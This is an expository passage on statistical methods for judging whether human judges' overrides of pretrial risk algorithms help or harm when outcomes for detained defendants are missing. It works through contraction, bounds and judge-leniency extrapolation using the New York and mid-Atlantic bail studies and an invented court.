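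Lakkaraju and colleagues divide failures by all the cases judged, so they would report 7% for the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues do the same when they compare release rates in New York. Angelova and colleagues divide by the number of people released, so they would report 10%. The choice doesn't affect the comparison with the strict judge, because both sides release 140 people, but it matters when release rates differ. Jailing 40 more people at random takes no skill, yet it cuts the failures per case judged from 13.5% to 10.5%, because people in jail cannot miss court.

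Even at equal release rates, 14 failures against 18 is weak evidence. The two judges saw different people, and with 200 cases each, the gap has a standard error of about 5 failures. If each judge had heard 2,000 cases with the same failure rates, the gap would have been 40 failures with a standard error of about 17, and we could be fairly confident that it was not due to chance.

### What contraction adds about overrides

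Suppose the algorithm's cutoff would release 140 of every 200 people in this court, and the strict judge's disagreements with it count as overrides. The judge released 110 of those 140 people, and 9 of those 110 failed. The judge detained the other 30, so these harsh overrides have no recorded outcome. The judge also released 30 people whom the algorithm would have detained, and 9 of these lenient overrides failed.

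The contraction estimate is about 14 failures in the algorithm's release group for a caseload like this one. The 110 people whom the judge also released account for 9 of them, so about 5 of the 30 harshly overridden defendants would have failed. The judge's harsh overrides therefore prevented about 5 failures, while the lenient ones allowed 9, the same gap of 4 as in the table. The sample is so small that the true number prevented could easily be anything from zero to a dozen.

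Contraction is useful only for some harsh overrides. Lenient overrides don't need it, because the court has already recorded their outcomes. Contraction can make the most lenient judge's decisions stricter but never more lenient, because outcomes are missing for the 20 people that judge detained. If some of those 20 were harsh overrides, contraction cannot show whether they were mistakes. It also can't evaluate an algorithm that would release 95% of defendants, unless the analyst extrapolates beyond the most lenient judge's release rate.

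This limits what a court can learn about whether it could safely release more people, but it matters less if the court wants to know whether its stricter judges are jailing the right people.

At a child-protection hotline, the analyst would start with the worker who screens in the most reports and remove that worker's reports with the lowest predicted risk. The analyst would then estimate what other workers missed in their lenient overrides, when they screened out families against the algorithm's recommendation.

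### What has to be true

The two judges' caseloads must be comparable. If the lenient judge sits on weekday mornings and hears mostly shoplifting cases, the 14 failures come from an easier group of defendants, and the strict judge looks worse because of harder cases. An analyst can compare the recorded characteristics of the two caseloads, but has to rely on how the court assigns cases to balance the unrecorded ones. Contraction is therefore most credible where a rota or shift pattern assigns the cases.

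The lenient decision-maker must also have enough cases, since the whole estimate depends on them. Choosing the most lenient person can make the problem worse, because it favors people whose observed leniency is partly due to chance. A judge who would release 85% of defendants in the long run will often release anywhere from 80% to 90% of a set of 200. In a court with dozens of judges, the one with the highest release rate may just have had a run of harmless defendants.

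Finally, the algorithm must agree with the lenient judge about most of the people that judge detained. Contraction counts those 20 detentions as the algorithm's, although a human made them. Suppose the algorithm, deciding all 200 cases itself, would have released 5 of the 20. To stay at 140 releases, it would have had to detain 5 more of the people in the contracted group. If one of those 5 had failed, the algorithm's release group would contain 135 people with 13 failures, plus 5 people with unknown outcomes. The total would be between 13 and 18 failures, or 6.5% to 9% of cases judged. At the upper end, the algorithm only ties with the strict judge. If the algorithm and the lenient judge had disagreed about 10 of the 20, the range would be wider and the comparison would be inconclusive.

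Lakkaraju and colleagues tested contraction on simulated cases, where they knew every outcome. Each case had one risk factor available to both the judges and the algorithm, one only to the judges, and one to neither. The accuracy of the estimates depended on how many cases the most lenient person had decided, how lenient that person was, and how often the algorithm agreed with that person's rejections. They also applied contraction to real records, which shows that analysts can use the method on ordinary data, but not how accurate its estimates were.

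*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that contraction, like imputation and weighting, needs overlap. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, outcomes for those defendants are missing even from the most lenient judge's cases.

### Bail in New York City

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018; working paper 2017) applied the idea to New York, using groups of judges instead of one. Their data covered 758,027 defendants who were arrested between November 2008 and November 2013 and had a bail decision. They trained their algorithm on the released defendants in one part of the data and evaluated it on a separate part.

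Within a given borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, the judge who hears a case depends on who is on duty, not on a lottery. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only within these groups of cases, using the 577 groups with at least five judges, which held 56.5% of the cases. Within groups, defendants' recorded characteristics did not appear to vary with the judge's leniency.

They then sorted the judges into five equal groups by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the other groups released 76.3%, 73.3%, 69.4% and 60.6%. Pooling judges makes the samples much larger and reduces the risk that one unusually lucky judge determines the result.

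If the second group of judges had chosen their additional detentions in order of predicted risk, all of them would have come from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants. (This figure is larger than the 6.6-point difference in release rates because the most lenient judges had already detained many of the people in that 12.0%.) Only 33.2% of the additional detentions did. The judges detained the rest from lower in the risk ranking while releasing people with a higher predicted risk.

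The algorithm could still have been wrong about who was riskier. To test this, the researchers started with the people released by the most lenient judges, removed those the algorithm rated riskiest, and compared missed court dates among the rest with those among people released by stricter judges.

| | Extra detentions by the stricter judges (percentage points) | Cut in missed court dates by the stricter judges | Cut by the algorithm with the same extra detentions | Extra detentions the algorithm needs to match the judges' cut (percentage points) |
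|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient group | 6.6 | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 |
| Average of the four stricter groups | 13.0 | 18.7% | 32.9% | 6.3 |

The judges who became stricter prevented some missed court dates, but the algorithm could have prevented as many with about half the additional detentions. These figures can be calculated without outcomes for anyone in jail.

The algorithm did not exist when the judges made their decisions, so these disagreements are not literally overrides. If the judges had seen its recommendations, they might have decided differently, but the calculation would be the same.

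#### Were the lenient judges unusually skilled?

The lenient judges may have been better than others at spotting high-risk defendants from things the files leave out, such as their manner in court. The algorithm would then have started from a group these judges had already screened, and some of its apparent success would be due to their skill. In a simple example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a lenient judge correctly detains everyone with some unrecorded warning sign, so an algorithm that starts with that judge's released defendants never has to make a decision about anyone with that sign.

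They tested for this by training a new model only on people released by the most lenient judges, then using it to predict missed court dates among people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had screened unusually well, the model would have learned from a safer group and predicted too few missed court dates for the other judges' defendants. Its predictions were close to the actual rates for all four groups of stricter judges, across the whole range of risk.

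This is good evidence against a large advantage for the lenient judges, but it doesn't prove that private information played no part. A strict judge who reads people badly but detains many of them could release a group as safe as the one released by a lenient judge who reads people well. For that to explain the results, the differences in strictness and skill would have to cancel at every level of risk and in all four groups, which seems unlikely.

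#### Warnings and full re-ranking

Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated the effect of a warning that appears when a judge is about to release a high-risk defendant. The warning only adds detentions, so the recorded outcomes are enough to evaluate it. Detaining one more percentage point of defendants would have cut missed court dates by nearly 5%. With a risk threshold that they inferred from the second group's decisions, detention would have risen by 2.9 points and missed court dates would have fallen by 11.8%. Both estimates assume that judges obey every warning. If judges could override the warnings, the effect would depend on which ones they ignored, and past records can't show this.

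Contraction cannot evaluate the larger reform that the paper is best known for, in which the algorithm re-ranks all defendants and decides both whom to release and whom to detain. The paper estimated that re-ranking would cut missed court dates by about 25% at the judges' actual release rate of 73.6%. Alternatively, it estimated that the detention rate could fall from 26.4% to 15.4% with no increase in missed court dates. Judges had detained some of the people the algorithm would release, so the paper had to impute their outcomes from those of similar defendants who were released.

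The researchers used the lenient judges again to bound the error in the imputation. Suppose the most lenient judges released 90% of defendants at a certain level of predicted risk. The researchers kept the predicted rate of missed court dates for up to 90% of the defendants at that level and assumed a higher rate for the remaining 10%. In the most extreme case, they assumed that all of the remaining 10% would have missed court. The re-ranking then cut missed court dates by roughly 14% instead of 25%, which is 58.3% of the original estimate. It cut detention by about 5 percentage points instead of 11, or 44.2% of the original estimate.

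The result holds up well partly because most of the improvement came from detaining risky people whom the judges had released, and the court had recorded their outcomes. The New York data are strong evidence that many lenient decisions were mistakes if the aim was to prevent missed court dates. The evidence on harsh decisions is also good where a more lenient judge would have released the defendant, but weaker for those whom nearly every judge detained.

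### Modelling the missing outcomes instead

Contraction discards most of the data because it uses outcomes only from the most lenient decision-maker. It also cannot evaluate release rates higher than that person's. *Evaluating Decision Makers over Selectively Labelled Data* (Laine, Hyttinen and Mathioudakis, 2020) proposes a method that uses every decision-maker's cases and does not have this limit, but it requires stronger assumptions.

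Some methods treat a detention as evidence of what the judge saw. If a judge who releases 90% of defendants detains a man whose file looks harmless, the judge probably noticed something worrying that is not in the file. The same detention by a judge who releases only 50% would be much weaker evidence. For a rough estimate, we can assume that the judges rank people on a single unrecorded factor with a bell-shaped distribution and detain those who score highest. The people detained by the 90% judge would then average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on that factor, and those detained by the 50% judge about 0.8.

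In the full method, the analyst first fits a statistical model in which a recorded risk factor and an unrecorded one affect both the judge's decision and the defendant's conduct, and each judge has their own level of leniency. For each detained defendant, the analyst then infers the likely values of the unrecorded factor from the defendant's file and the leniency of the judge who detained them. The analyst fills in the missing outcome with the chance of misconduct that those values imply. The completed data can be used to evaluate an algorithm at any release rate.

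Laine and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated data, where they knew the true failure rates. In their basic set-up, 50 decision-makers with release rates between 10% and 90% shared 5,000 cases, and the model-based method gave more accurate and less variable estimates than contraction. When no decision-maker released more than half of the defendants, contraction gave no estimate for release rates above 50%, but the model-based method still did.

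An early draft includes a simulation with 14 decision-makers and 9,000 cases, in which the decision-makers behaved as Lakkaraju and colleagues had assumed. Contraction's estimates of the failure rate were off by 0.27 percentage points on average and the new method's by 0.14, and both errors are too small to matter for most purposes. When the algorithm under evaluation made its decisions at random, the average error was 3 percentage points for contraction and 0.3 for the new method. Contraction did much worse in this case because the agreement condition was severely violated. A random algorithm would have released most of the people whom the lenient judge detained, but contraction counts them as detained, which makes the algorithm look better than it is.

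Laine and colleagues also objected to how Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated human judges. Those judges sorted their whole caseload by risk and released a fixed share, so whether one defendant was released depended on who else was on the list. A real judge decides each case as it comes, and it would be unethical to jail someone today to release someone else tomorrow. Laine and colleagues instead simulated judges who decided each case independently.

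The accuracy of the model-based method depends on the model being right. The basic simulations favoured the method because they generated data with the same kind of equations that it then fitted. The model also assumes that all judges weigh the recorded and unrecorded factors in the same way and differ only in leniency. This is a strong assumption for a study of overrides, because even a detention based on something irrelevant would count as a sign of real danger, making harsh overrides look more accurate than they were.

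Contraction seems the better choice when a court has a very lenient judge with thousands of cases, because it relies on recorded outcomes. If the most lenient judge releases only half of the defendants, the model may be the only way to estimate outcomes at higher release rates, but the analyst should then vary the model's assumptions and report how much the estimates change.

### Bounding what a strict judge did not see

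An analyst can also use lenient judges, without an algorithm or a model of how judges think, to narrow the worst-case range for how often a particular kind of defendant would miss court if released. Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 defendants who have never missed a court date and releases 95, of whom 6 miss court. We don't know what the other 5 would have done, so between 6 and 11 of the 100 would have missed court if all had been released.

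Because the court assigns cases more or less at random, the same range applies to the strict judge's 100 defendants. The strict judge releases 70 of them, and 5 miss court. So between 1 and 6 of the 30 detained defendants would have missed court if released, a rate of 3% to 20%. From the strict judge's records alone, that rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

In general, let L be the share of such defendants whom the lenient judge releases and m the share of all such defendants who go on to fail after this judge releases them. For the strict judge, call the same two quantities S and n. The failure rate among the people the strict judge detained is then between

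(m − n) / (1 − S) and (m + 1 − L − n) / (1 − S).

The width of the range is (1 − L)/(1 − S), the lenient judge's detention rate divided by the strict judge's. In the example it is 5/30, or about 17 points. The width is zero if the lenient judge releases everyone, and if the two judges release the same share, the range is as wide as it would be without the lenient judge. With small samples, the calculated ends can fall below 0% or above 100%, or be wrong by chance, so an analyst needs standard errors for both.

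### Testing for prediction mistakes

Ranges like these can show that a judge made mistakes, which no single decision can show. Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024) turns such ranges into a statistical test and applies it to New York judges.

Suppose the same strict judge also sees 100 defendants who have missed several court dates and releases 40 of them. Of those 40, 16 miss court again, a failure rate of 40%. The judge has also jailed 30 people with clean records, at most 20% of whom would have missed court.

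Private information can't explain this pattern if the judge is trying to prevent missed court dates. If she applies one risk threshold to everyone and her view of the risks is accurate, every group she releases should have an average failure rate below the threshold, and every group she detains should have one above it. This holds whatever she learned in the courtroom, because that information already shaped whom she released and whom she detained. But she released a group that failed 40% of the time and detained one that would have failed at most 20% of the time, so no single threshold fits her decisions. Rambachan calls this a misranking.

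The conclusion depends on what we assume the judge cares about. If she thinks that jail harms some defendants more than others, for example because of their age, she could reasonably use different thresholds for different people. The analyst therefore has to name the characteristics that may affect how the judge values the outcome, and compare only defendants who share them. In one version, the judge's threshold may vary by race, but a record of missed court dates may affect her decision only through the risk it signals. Economists call this assumption an *exclusion restriction*.

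Rambachan proves that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every characteristic may affect the judge's preferences, or if the missing outcomes could take any value, then any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate predictions. A judge who fails the test either makes systematic prediction mistakes or has preferences that the analyst ruled out. In the example, anyone defending the judge would have to explain why she would think it worse to jail people who keep missing court than people who have never missed it.

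#### What the test found

Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges between 2008 and 2013 made systematic mistakes in predicting, from defendants' recorded characteristics, who would miss court. He repeated the test with several exclusion restrictions and several ways of bounding the missing outcomes. The mistakes were concentrated among the lowest- and highest-risk defendants. Judges distinguished between these two groups, but less sharply than the difference in actual risk justified.

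The figure is a minimum because a judge can pass the test and still predict badly. If only 7 of the 40 released defendants with bad records had missed court, their failure rate would have been 17.5%, below the 20% upper limit for the detained group. The judge would then pass even if the detained group's true rate were 3%.

For the same reason, the 20% doesn't contradict Angelova and colleagues' estimate that 90% of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than the algorithm. A judge can do worse in the same-rate comparison and still make decisions that some combination of preferences and private information could justify. Rambachan counts a judge only if no such combination allowed by his assumptions can justify their decisions. The two studies also cover different cities, and the mid-Atlantic judges had seen the recommendations of the algorithm they were compared with.

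Rambachan also argues that the New York comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues rests on more assumptions than it appears to. They pooled the judges' decisions, which in his analysis supports conclusions about mistakes only if all judges have the same preferences, those preferences don't depend on the defendant's characteristics, and all judges have equally good private information. He tests each judge separately and makes none of these assumptions. The resulting test is less informative, since it can identify some judges who predict badly but doesn't measure how far each of the others is from the algorithm.

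He then estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who had failed the test. He scored each policy by a weighted average of the failure rate among released defendants and the share of defendants detained, assuming the worst about the missing outcomes. Replacing these judges' decisions only at the two ends of the risk range, where the mistakes occurred, was never worse than keeping them, and it improved the score by up to 20%. Replacing all of their decisions had mixed results, and with some weights the score was up to 25% worse than under the judges.

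For a court that already uses an algorithm, this suggests restricting overrides for defendants with very high or very low scores and letting judges override it for everyone in between. The evidence for this is indirect, because the judges Rambachan studied were not overriding the algorithm he used to replace them.

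## Judge-leniency designs: extrapolating across randomly assigned decision-makers

Bounds based on lenient judges stay wide when even the most lenient judge detains many people. Angelova and colleagues get a single estimate by assuming that the pattern across judges continues beyond the most lenient one. They plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants the judge released, draw a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcome would be missing. The line's height there is their estimate of the misconduct rate if the court had released everyone.

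Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city. They released the study as a working paper in 2023 and published it in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. The main findings in the published abstract match those in the working paper, which is the source of the detailed figures below.

### One number for every judge

The same-rate comparison needs the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate. If a(X) is a defendant's risk score and s is the cutoff that gives this release rate, the algorithm's misconduct rate is

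M_s = E[Y* | a(X) ≤ s].

M_s is the average misconduct potential of everyone at or below the cutoff, and no judge's choices affect it. If a rota gives each judge a comparable mix of defendants, M_s is also the same in every judge's caseload, so the analyst can estimate it from all the judges' records.

A single judge would be enough if she released everyone with a score at or below the cutoff, because the court would then have outcomes for that whole group. Her records would work just as well if she detained most people above the cutoff, as a judge who follows the algorithm closely might. When no judge releases the whole group, the analyst has to extrapolate.

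Suppose four judges share the invented court's caseload equally, so that each hears 200 of the 800 defendants whom the algorithm would release.

| Judge | Released, of 200 | Release rate | Misconduct cases | Misconduct rate among the released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 80% | 18 | 11.3% |
| B | 170 | 85% | 20 | 11.8% |
| C | 180 | 90% | 22 | 12.2% |
| D | 190 | 95% | 24 | 12.6% |

A straight line through the four points reaches a misconduct rate of about 13% at a release rate of 100%. If 13% is right, 104 of the 800 defendants would have committed misconduct had all been released. The court recorded 84 cases among the 700 whom the judges released, which leaves 20 among the 100 harshly overridden defendants. That is below the break-even figure of 25, so the overrides were slightly harmful.

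This verdict requires a very precise estimate. If the 13% has a standard error of one point, the 104 cases could easily be 96 or 112, and the number of offenders among the harsh overrides could be 12 or 28. That range includes 25, so the overrides may have helped or harmed.

In this court the error would be larger still. Each judge's rate comes from fewer than 200 released people and has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Extending a line through the four judges' rates to 100% release gives an estimate with a standard error of about 3 points, or 24 offenders. The court would need about nine times as many cases to reduce that error to one point.

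### Nine cutoffs and 62 judges

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city release different shares of defendants, from just above 70% to over 95%, so one extrapolation isn't enough. Angelova and colleagues repeat it for a series of cutoffs. At each one they

1. take only the defendants with an arrest-risk score at or below the cutoff,
2. calculate each judge's release rate and misconduct rate for those defendants,
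3. fit a line across the 62 judges, giving more weight to judges whose misconduct rates are more precise, and
4. read off the height of the line at 100% release.

They do this for nine cutoffs, from 15 to 23 points. A cutoff of 23 covers everyone in the data. The table shows five of the nine. The city's actual cutoff for recommending release is 18.

| Score cutoff | Share of defendants the algorithm would release | Misconduct rate, straight line | Misconduct rate, local line |
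|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| 17 | 79.9% | 13.0% | 12.1% |
| 18 | 84.5% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| 20 | 92.1% | 14.2% | 13.1% |
| 23 | 100% | 14.7% | 13.5% |

The local line gives more weight to the judges whose release rates are closest to 100%. The main results use the straight line, whose standard errors run from 0.7 points at the lowest cutoff to 1.0 at the highest.

A judge's release rate rarely matches one of these cutoffs, so the researchers join the nine estimates with straight lines. For a judge who released 82% of all defendants, the comparison point lies between the cutoffs of 17 and 18, at about 13.4%. If 16% of the people she released committed misconduct, her ΔM is about 2.6 percentage points.

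The court sits day and night, with a core group of judges working daytime shifts and others covering nights, weekends and holidays. People arrested late on a Saturday may differ from those arrested on a Tuesday morning, so assignment is close to random only among defendants who come in during the same shift and period. The researchers therefore use a regression to adjust each judge's rates for shift and period. The adjustment assumes that a given shift raises or lowers every judge's rates by the same amount, so a judge who is lenient by day must also be lenient by night.

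### Results for the mid-Atlantic judges

On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate (standard error 0.5), a difference of about 15% of the average misconduct rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 points), and an estimated 69% did worse than random release (standard error 14.1 points).

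To see where the gap comes from, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' release decisions from the characteristics the algorithm uses. They then extrapolated the misconduct rate that would result from releasing defendants in that predicted order. This rate was 0.5 points higher than the algorithm's, with a standard error about as large. The other 1.9 points of the gap came from decisions that departed from the judges' usual pattern. Judges therefore seem to lose most of the accuracy through these individual departures, and less of it by consistently misreading the file.

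Based on the published averages, the extrapolation accounts for about 0.6 of the 2.4 points. Released defendants offended at a rate of 15.9% overall, and about 14.4% if the algorithm had recommended their release, so the judges were 1.5 points behind on recorded outcomes alone. The extrapolation lowers the algorithm's rate from 14.4% to 13.8%, which adds the 0.6 points. The judges also released slightly fewer defendants than the algorithm (83% versus 84.5%), and matching the release rates adds roughly another 0.3.

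For the judges to match the algorithm on average, the defendants in their harsh overrides would have had to offend at a rate of 27% to 30%. That is about twice the rate among released defendants with the same recommendation, and close to the 29% rate among defendants in the lenient overrides, whom the algorithm placed in its highest risk band. A group the algorithm rated as lower risk could offend that often only if the judges had excellent private information, so the average result doesn't depend much on the exact extrapolated rate.

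### Would the detained really have offended less?

The extrapolation has an odd implication. Released defendants offended at 15.9%, but the estimate for all defendants is 14.7%. If 83% of defendants were released, the rate for the detained is

(14.7% − 0.83 × 15.9%) / 0.17 ≈ 9%.

The judges would then have jailed people who were much safer than the people they sent home. Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everyone. This holds for the rate among released defendants, but the total number of misconduct cases would still have risen by about 580 over the whole period.

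The detained defendants may not have been especially dangerous. Judges in this court see little beyond the written report, and many defendants are in jail because they couldn't pay bail.

But there are reasons to doubt the 9%. Detained defendants had longer criminal records than released ones, and the algorithm's scores, which depend partly on those records, predict misconduct well among released defendants. Splitting the estimate by the algorithm's recommendation gives more reason for doubt.

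| Algorithm's recommendation | Share of all cases | Misconduct among the released (recorded) | Misconduct among the detained (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 84.5% | 14% | about 9% |
| Detention | 15.5% | 29% | about 9% |

The 9% for harsh overrides, in the top row, is believable if judges often reacted to things that don't predict misconduct. The 9% in the bottom row is much harder to accept because it implies that the people judges detained in the highest risk band would have offended at less than a third of the rate of those released from it, even though the detained people had more earlier arrests and were more often on parole or probation. Release from this band may have depended on who paid bail, since 82% of those released had money bail, but that would at most make the two groups similar.

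The most likely explanation is error in the extrapolated rates. A standard error of 1 percentage point on the 14.7% produces a standard error of nearly 6 points in the rate for all detained people, so the true rate, estimated at 9%, could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20%. For the harsh overrides alone, the standard error is about 7 points. For people whom both the algorithm and the judges would detain, an error of one point in the 14.7% changes the implied rate by about 14 points.

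If this last group would have offended at 29%, like the people released from the same band, the rate for the whole population would be about 16.2% instead of 14.7%, and random release would do slightly worse than the judges did on average. The finding that most judges are no better than random would probably disappear. The comparison with the algorithm deserves more confidence, because it would hardly change for judges who release less than 84.5% of defendants. At those release rates, the algorithm would detain this group too.

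#### The shape of the line

Fitting a straight line assumes that misconduct rates change linearly as judges approach full release. All judges would have the same misconduct rate if they released everyone, whatever their skill, because they would not be selecting whom to release. Below 100% release, skilled judges have lower misconduct rates than unskilled judges who release the same share. The fitted line averages over these differences, so it can mislead if skill and leniency are correlated.

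If the more lenient judges are also more skilled, the defendants they release will have low misconduct rates partly because of that skill, and a line fitted through all the judges will underestimate the misconduct rate at 100% release. That would make the algorithm look better than it is. Angelova and colleagues report that the judges who beat the algorithm are spread evenly across the range of release rates. This is evidence against the problem, although the method for identifying those judges uses the same extrapolated rates.

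The local line is less exposed to this problem because it relies more on judges with release rates near 100%. Its estimate for the whole population is 13.5% (standard error 1.3), which makes the judges look even worse than the straight line does. Taken literally, it implies that only about 2% of the detained would have offended, which is harder to believe than the straight line's 9%. The local line makes a weaker assumption than the straight line, but its standard error is larger.

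#### What changes when the method changes

Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with other methods, outcomes and groups of defendants.

| Version | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Local line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and period | 97% | 41% |
| Line extended only to the most lenient judge, then bounds | 87% to 90% | Not reported |
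| Steps instead of segments between cutoffs | 88% to 92% | Not reported |
| Missed court appearances only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Defendants with felony charges only | 78% | 14% |

The version with bounds is the most useful check on the extrapolation. At each cutoff, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate. For the remaining defendants, they assumed first that none would have offended and then that all would have. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The bounds are narrow because at the lower cutoffs at least one judge usually releases everyone, leaving little or nothing to extrapolate. The calculation still uses the line's height at the most lenient judge's release rate instead of that judge's own outcomes, which reduces the effect of chance but keeps some reliance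 on the line.

In every version and subgroup, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. These checks use the same judges and mostly the same cases, so they aren't independent confirmation, but they make it unlikely that one arbitrary choice produced the result. The share of judges who did worse than random release ranges from 14% to 92%, which supports the suspicion that this finding depends on details of the method.

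### What the assignment of judges must satisfy

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) describes judge assignment as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the decision but is not otherwise connected to the outcome. It gives three conditions.

*Relevance* means that different judges treat similar defendants differently. The mid-Atlantic data easily meet this condition. When a judge's release rate in her other cases is 10 percentage points higher, a defendant's chance of release is about 9.5 points higher.

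*Independence* means that assignment is unrelated to defendants' misconduct potential and to the information that only judges see. As with contraction, analysts can check this only for recorded characteristics. Angelova and colleagues tested 21 of them together and found that lenient and strict judges' defendants differed no more than chance would often produce (p = 0.28). Among defendants recommended for detention, the test came closer to rejecting balance (p = 0.06). In that group, homeless defendants tended to get judges whose release rates were about 0.3 points lower, a difference too small to be likely to matter. But the recorded characteristics might look balanced even if a clerk could send difficult cases to a strict judge.

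*Exclusion* means that the judge affects the recorded outcome only through the decision to release. Chen and colleagues say this holds automatically because the recorded outcome depends only on the release decision and the defendant's true label, Y*. That is correct if each defendant has a single Y*, but judges also choose the conditions of release, which could affect the outcome. The mid-Atlantic judges whom Angelova and colleagues classed as high-skill were 12.8 percentage points more likely than the others to order supervision at a given risk score, 9.3 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, and 9.9 points less likely to set money bail.

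If supervision prevents misconduct, some judges may have low misconduct rates because they are good at preventing it, even if they are no better at predicting it. A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain most of the difference of about 5 points between the high-skill and low-skill groups. If supervision reduced a defendant's risk from 16% to 12%, supervising another 12.8% of defendants would lower a judge's rate by about 0.5 points. Supervision could explain more of the difference, but it would need a large effect.

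Exclusion can also fail when release is delayed. A defendant who takes two months to raise bail still counts as released, but has less time to miss court or be arrested again. Judges who set high bail could have lower misconduct rates for that reason alone.

### Marginal cases

Many studies that use judges as an instrument estimate a different quantity from the one that the extrapolation gives. They compare judges and divide the difference in misconduct by the difference in release. In the invented court, judge C released 180 of 200 people and saw 22 misconduct cases, while judge D released 190 and saw 24. The ratio is

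(12% − 11%) / (95% − 90%) = 20%,

where 12% and 11% are misconduct cases as a share of all 200 people each judge saw. The 20% describes the *marginal* defendants, whose release depends on which judge they get. Everyone in the group would offend at 13%, according to the extrapolated line, so the marginal defendants are riskier than average.

Chen and colleagues use a general version of this ratio for any number of judges. They prove that it gives the rate for the whole group only if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the judge's influence on release is unrelated to the defendant's risk. This means that a lenient judge must raise the chance of release equally for risky and safe defendants, which Chen and colleagues consider a very strong condition.

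The invented court's records show that it doesn't meet this condition. Judge D saw 24 misconduct cases and detained 10 people, so the true rate for the group is between 24 and 34 out of 200, or 12% to 17%. The ratio's 20% is outside that range. When the condition fails, Chen and colleagues instead use bounds, which generalise the worst-case ranges to many decision-makers. Here the bounds would be 12% to 17%, because judge D's range lies inside those of the three stricter judges.

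This matters for overrides because they also affect defendants who are not marginal. Suppose the four judges rank defendants the same way and differ only in how many they release. Judge D would have released 60 of the 100 defendants in the harsh overrides, and the comparison between judges shows that 20% of those 60, or 12 people, would have offended. Even judge D would have detained the other 40. The ratio provides no evidence about them, so anywhere from 0 to 40 of them might have offended.

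Extending the straight line fills this gap by treating the people beyond judge D's limit like the marginal defendants, which implies that 8 of the 40 would have offended and gives the total of 20. If 13 or more of the 40 would have offended, the total would reach the break-even figure of 25. If judges agree about who is most dangerous, the people whom everyone detains are probably riskier than the marginal defendants, and the line will understate the accuracy of harsh overrides. If the unanimous detentions mostly reflect a shared mistake, the line will overstate that accuracy.

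#### Judges who disagree about who is risky

Treating the 20% as the rate of a particular group requires *monotonicity*, which means that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would release. Monotonicity fails if judges rank defendants differently. Suppose judge D releases 20 people whom judge C would have detained, and detains 10 whom judge C would have released. The 20 offend at 15%, which adds 3 cases, and the 10 would have offended at 10%, which removes 1. Judge D ends up with 10 more releases and 2 more misconduct cases, so the ratio is again 20%, but neither group offends at that rate.

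A study of overrides can't take monotonicity for granted, because it would imply that all judges are equally good at predicting misconduct. Judges with the same release rate would then have the same misconduct rate. In the mid-Atlantic data, the judge at the 90th percentile had a misconduct rate 6.6 points higher than the judge at the 10th. Some of that spread is chance, but Angelova and colleagues think much of it reflects differences in skill. Monotonicity also normally implies that misconduct rates rise as judges become more lenient. Among these judges the slope was −0.05, with a standard error of 0.08, so there was no sign of a rise.

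Extrapolating to full release requires a stable average relationship between release rates and misconduct rates that holds up to 100% release. It doesn't require monotonicity, because judges' disagreements about whom to detain have no effect when nobody is detained. Stability is a weaker requirement than monotonicity for measuring overrides, but the analyst can't check it beyond the release rates that judges reach.

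### Single judges

A chief judge might want to know which colleagues override the algorithm well, but the data are much less informative about individual judges than about the court as a whole. If a judge released 150 people and about 16% of them committed misconduct, the standard error of her misconduct rate is about 3 percentage points. The average gap between the judges and the algorithm is only 2.4 points, so a typical judge could easily appear better than the algorithm.

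For the same reason, counting the judges whose estimated rates are above the algorithm's gives the wrong share. The raw count is 76%, but Angelova and colleagues report 90% after correcting for sampling error. Their correction assumes that the judges' true differences from the algorithm follow a bell curve and that each estimate adds a random error of known size. Suppose, for illustration, that the true differences average 2.4 points with a standard deviation of 1.9. About 10% of judges then have a true difference below zero. If each estimate adds random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 25% of the estimates fall below zero.

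The 90% therefore depends partly on the assumed bell curve. A different correction, which doesn't require that shape, gave 92%.

*Shrinkage* applies the same reasoning to one judge by moving her estimate towards the average for all judges, and it moves the estimate further when she has fewer cases. For example, if two judges each appear to be 2 points better than the algorithm, then under the same illustrative bell curve, the estimate for the judge with fewer cases moves further towards the average.

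| | 150 people released | 1,500 people released |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference from the algorithm | 2 points better | 2 points better |
| Standard error | 3 points | about 1 point |
| Estimate after shrinkage | 1.1 points worse | 1.1 points better |
| Chance that the judge is truly better | about 25% | about 90% |

The first judge's good record is probably luck. The second judge's record is probably skill, although the raw figure still overstates it.

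To test whether their estimates of judges' performance persisted over time, Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. For the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half, they used the shrunken estimate from the earlier half to predict performance in the later half. Judges predicted to be one point worse than the algorithm were on average 0.69 points worse in the later cases (standard error 0.27). After allowing for noise, the correlation between the predictions and later performance was 0.64.

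This is reasonable evidence that some judges are persistently better than others. It doesn't test the extrapolation, because an error in the algorithm's estimated rate would affect both halves alike. The check is also less useful for choosing individual judges than one would expect from the 0.64, because the predictions explained only 8% of the variation in the later estimates before the allowance for noise, and a court would have only those noisy estimates.

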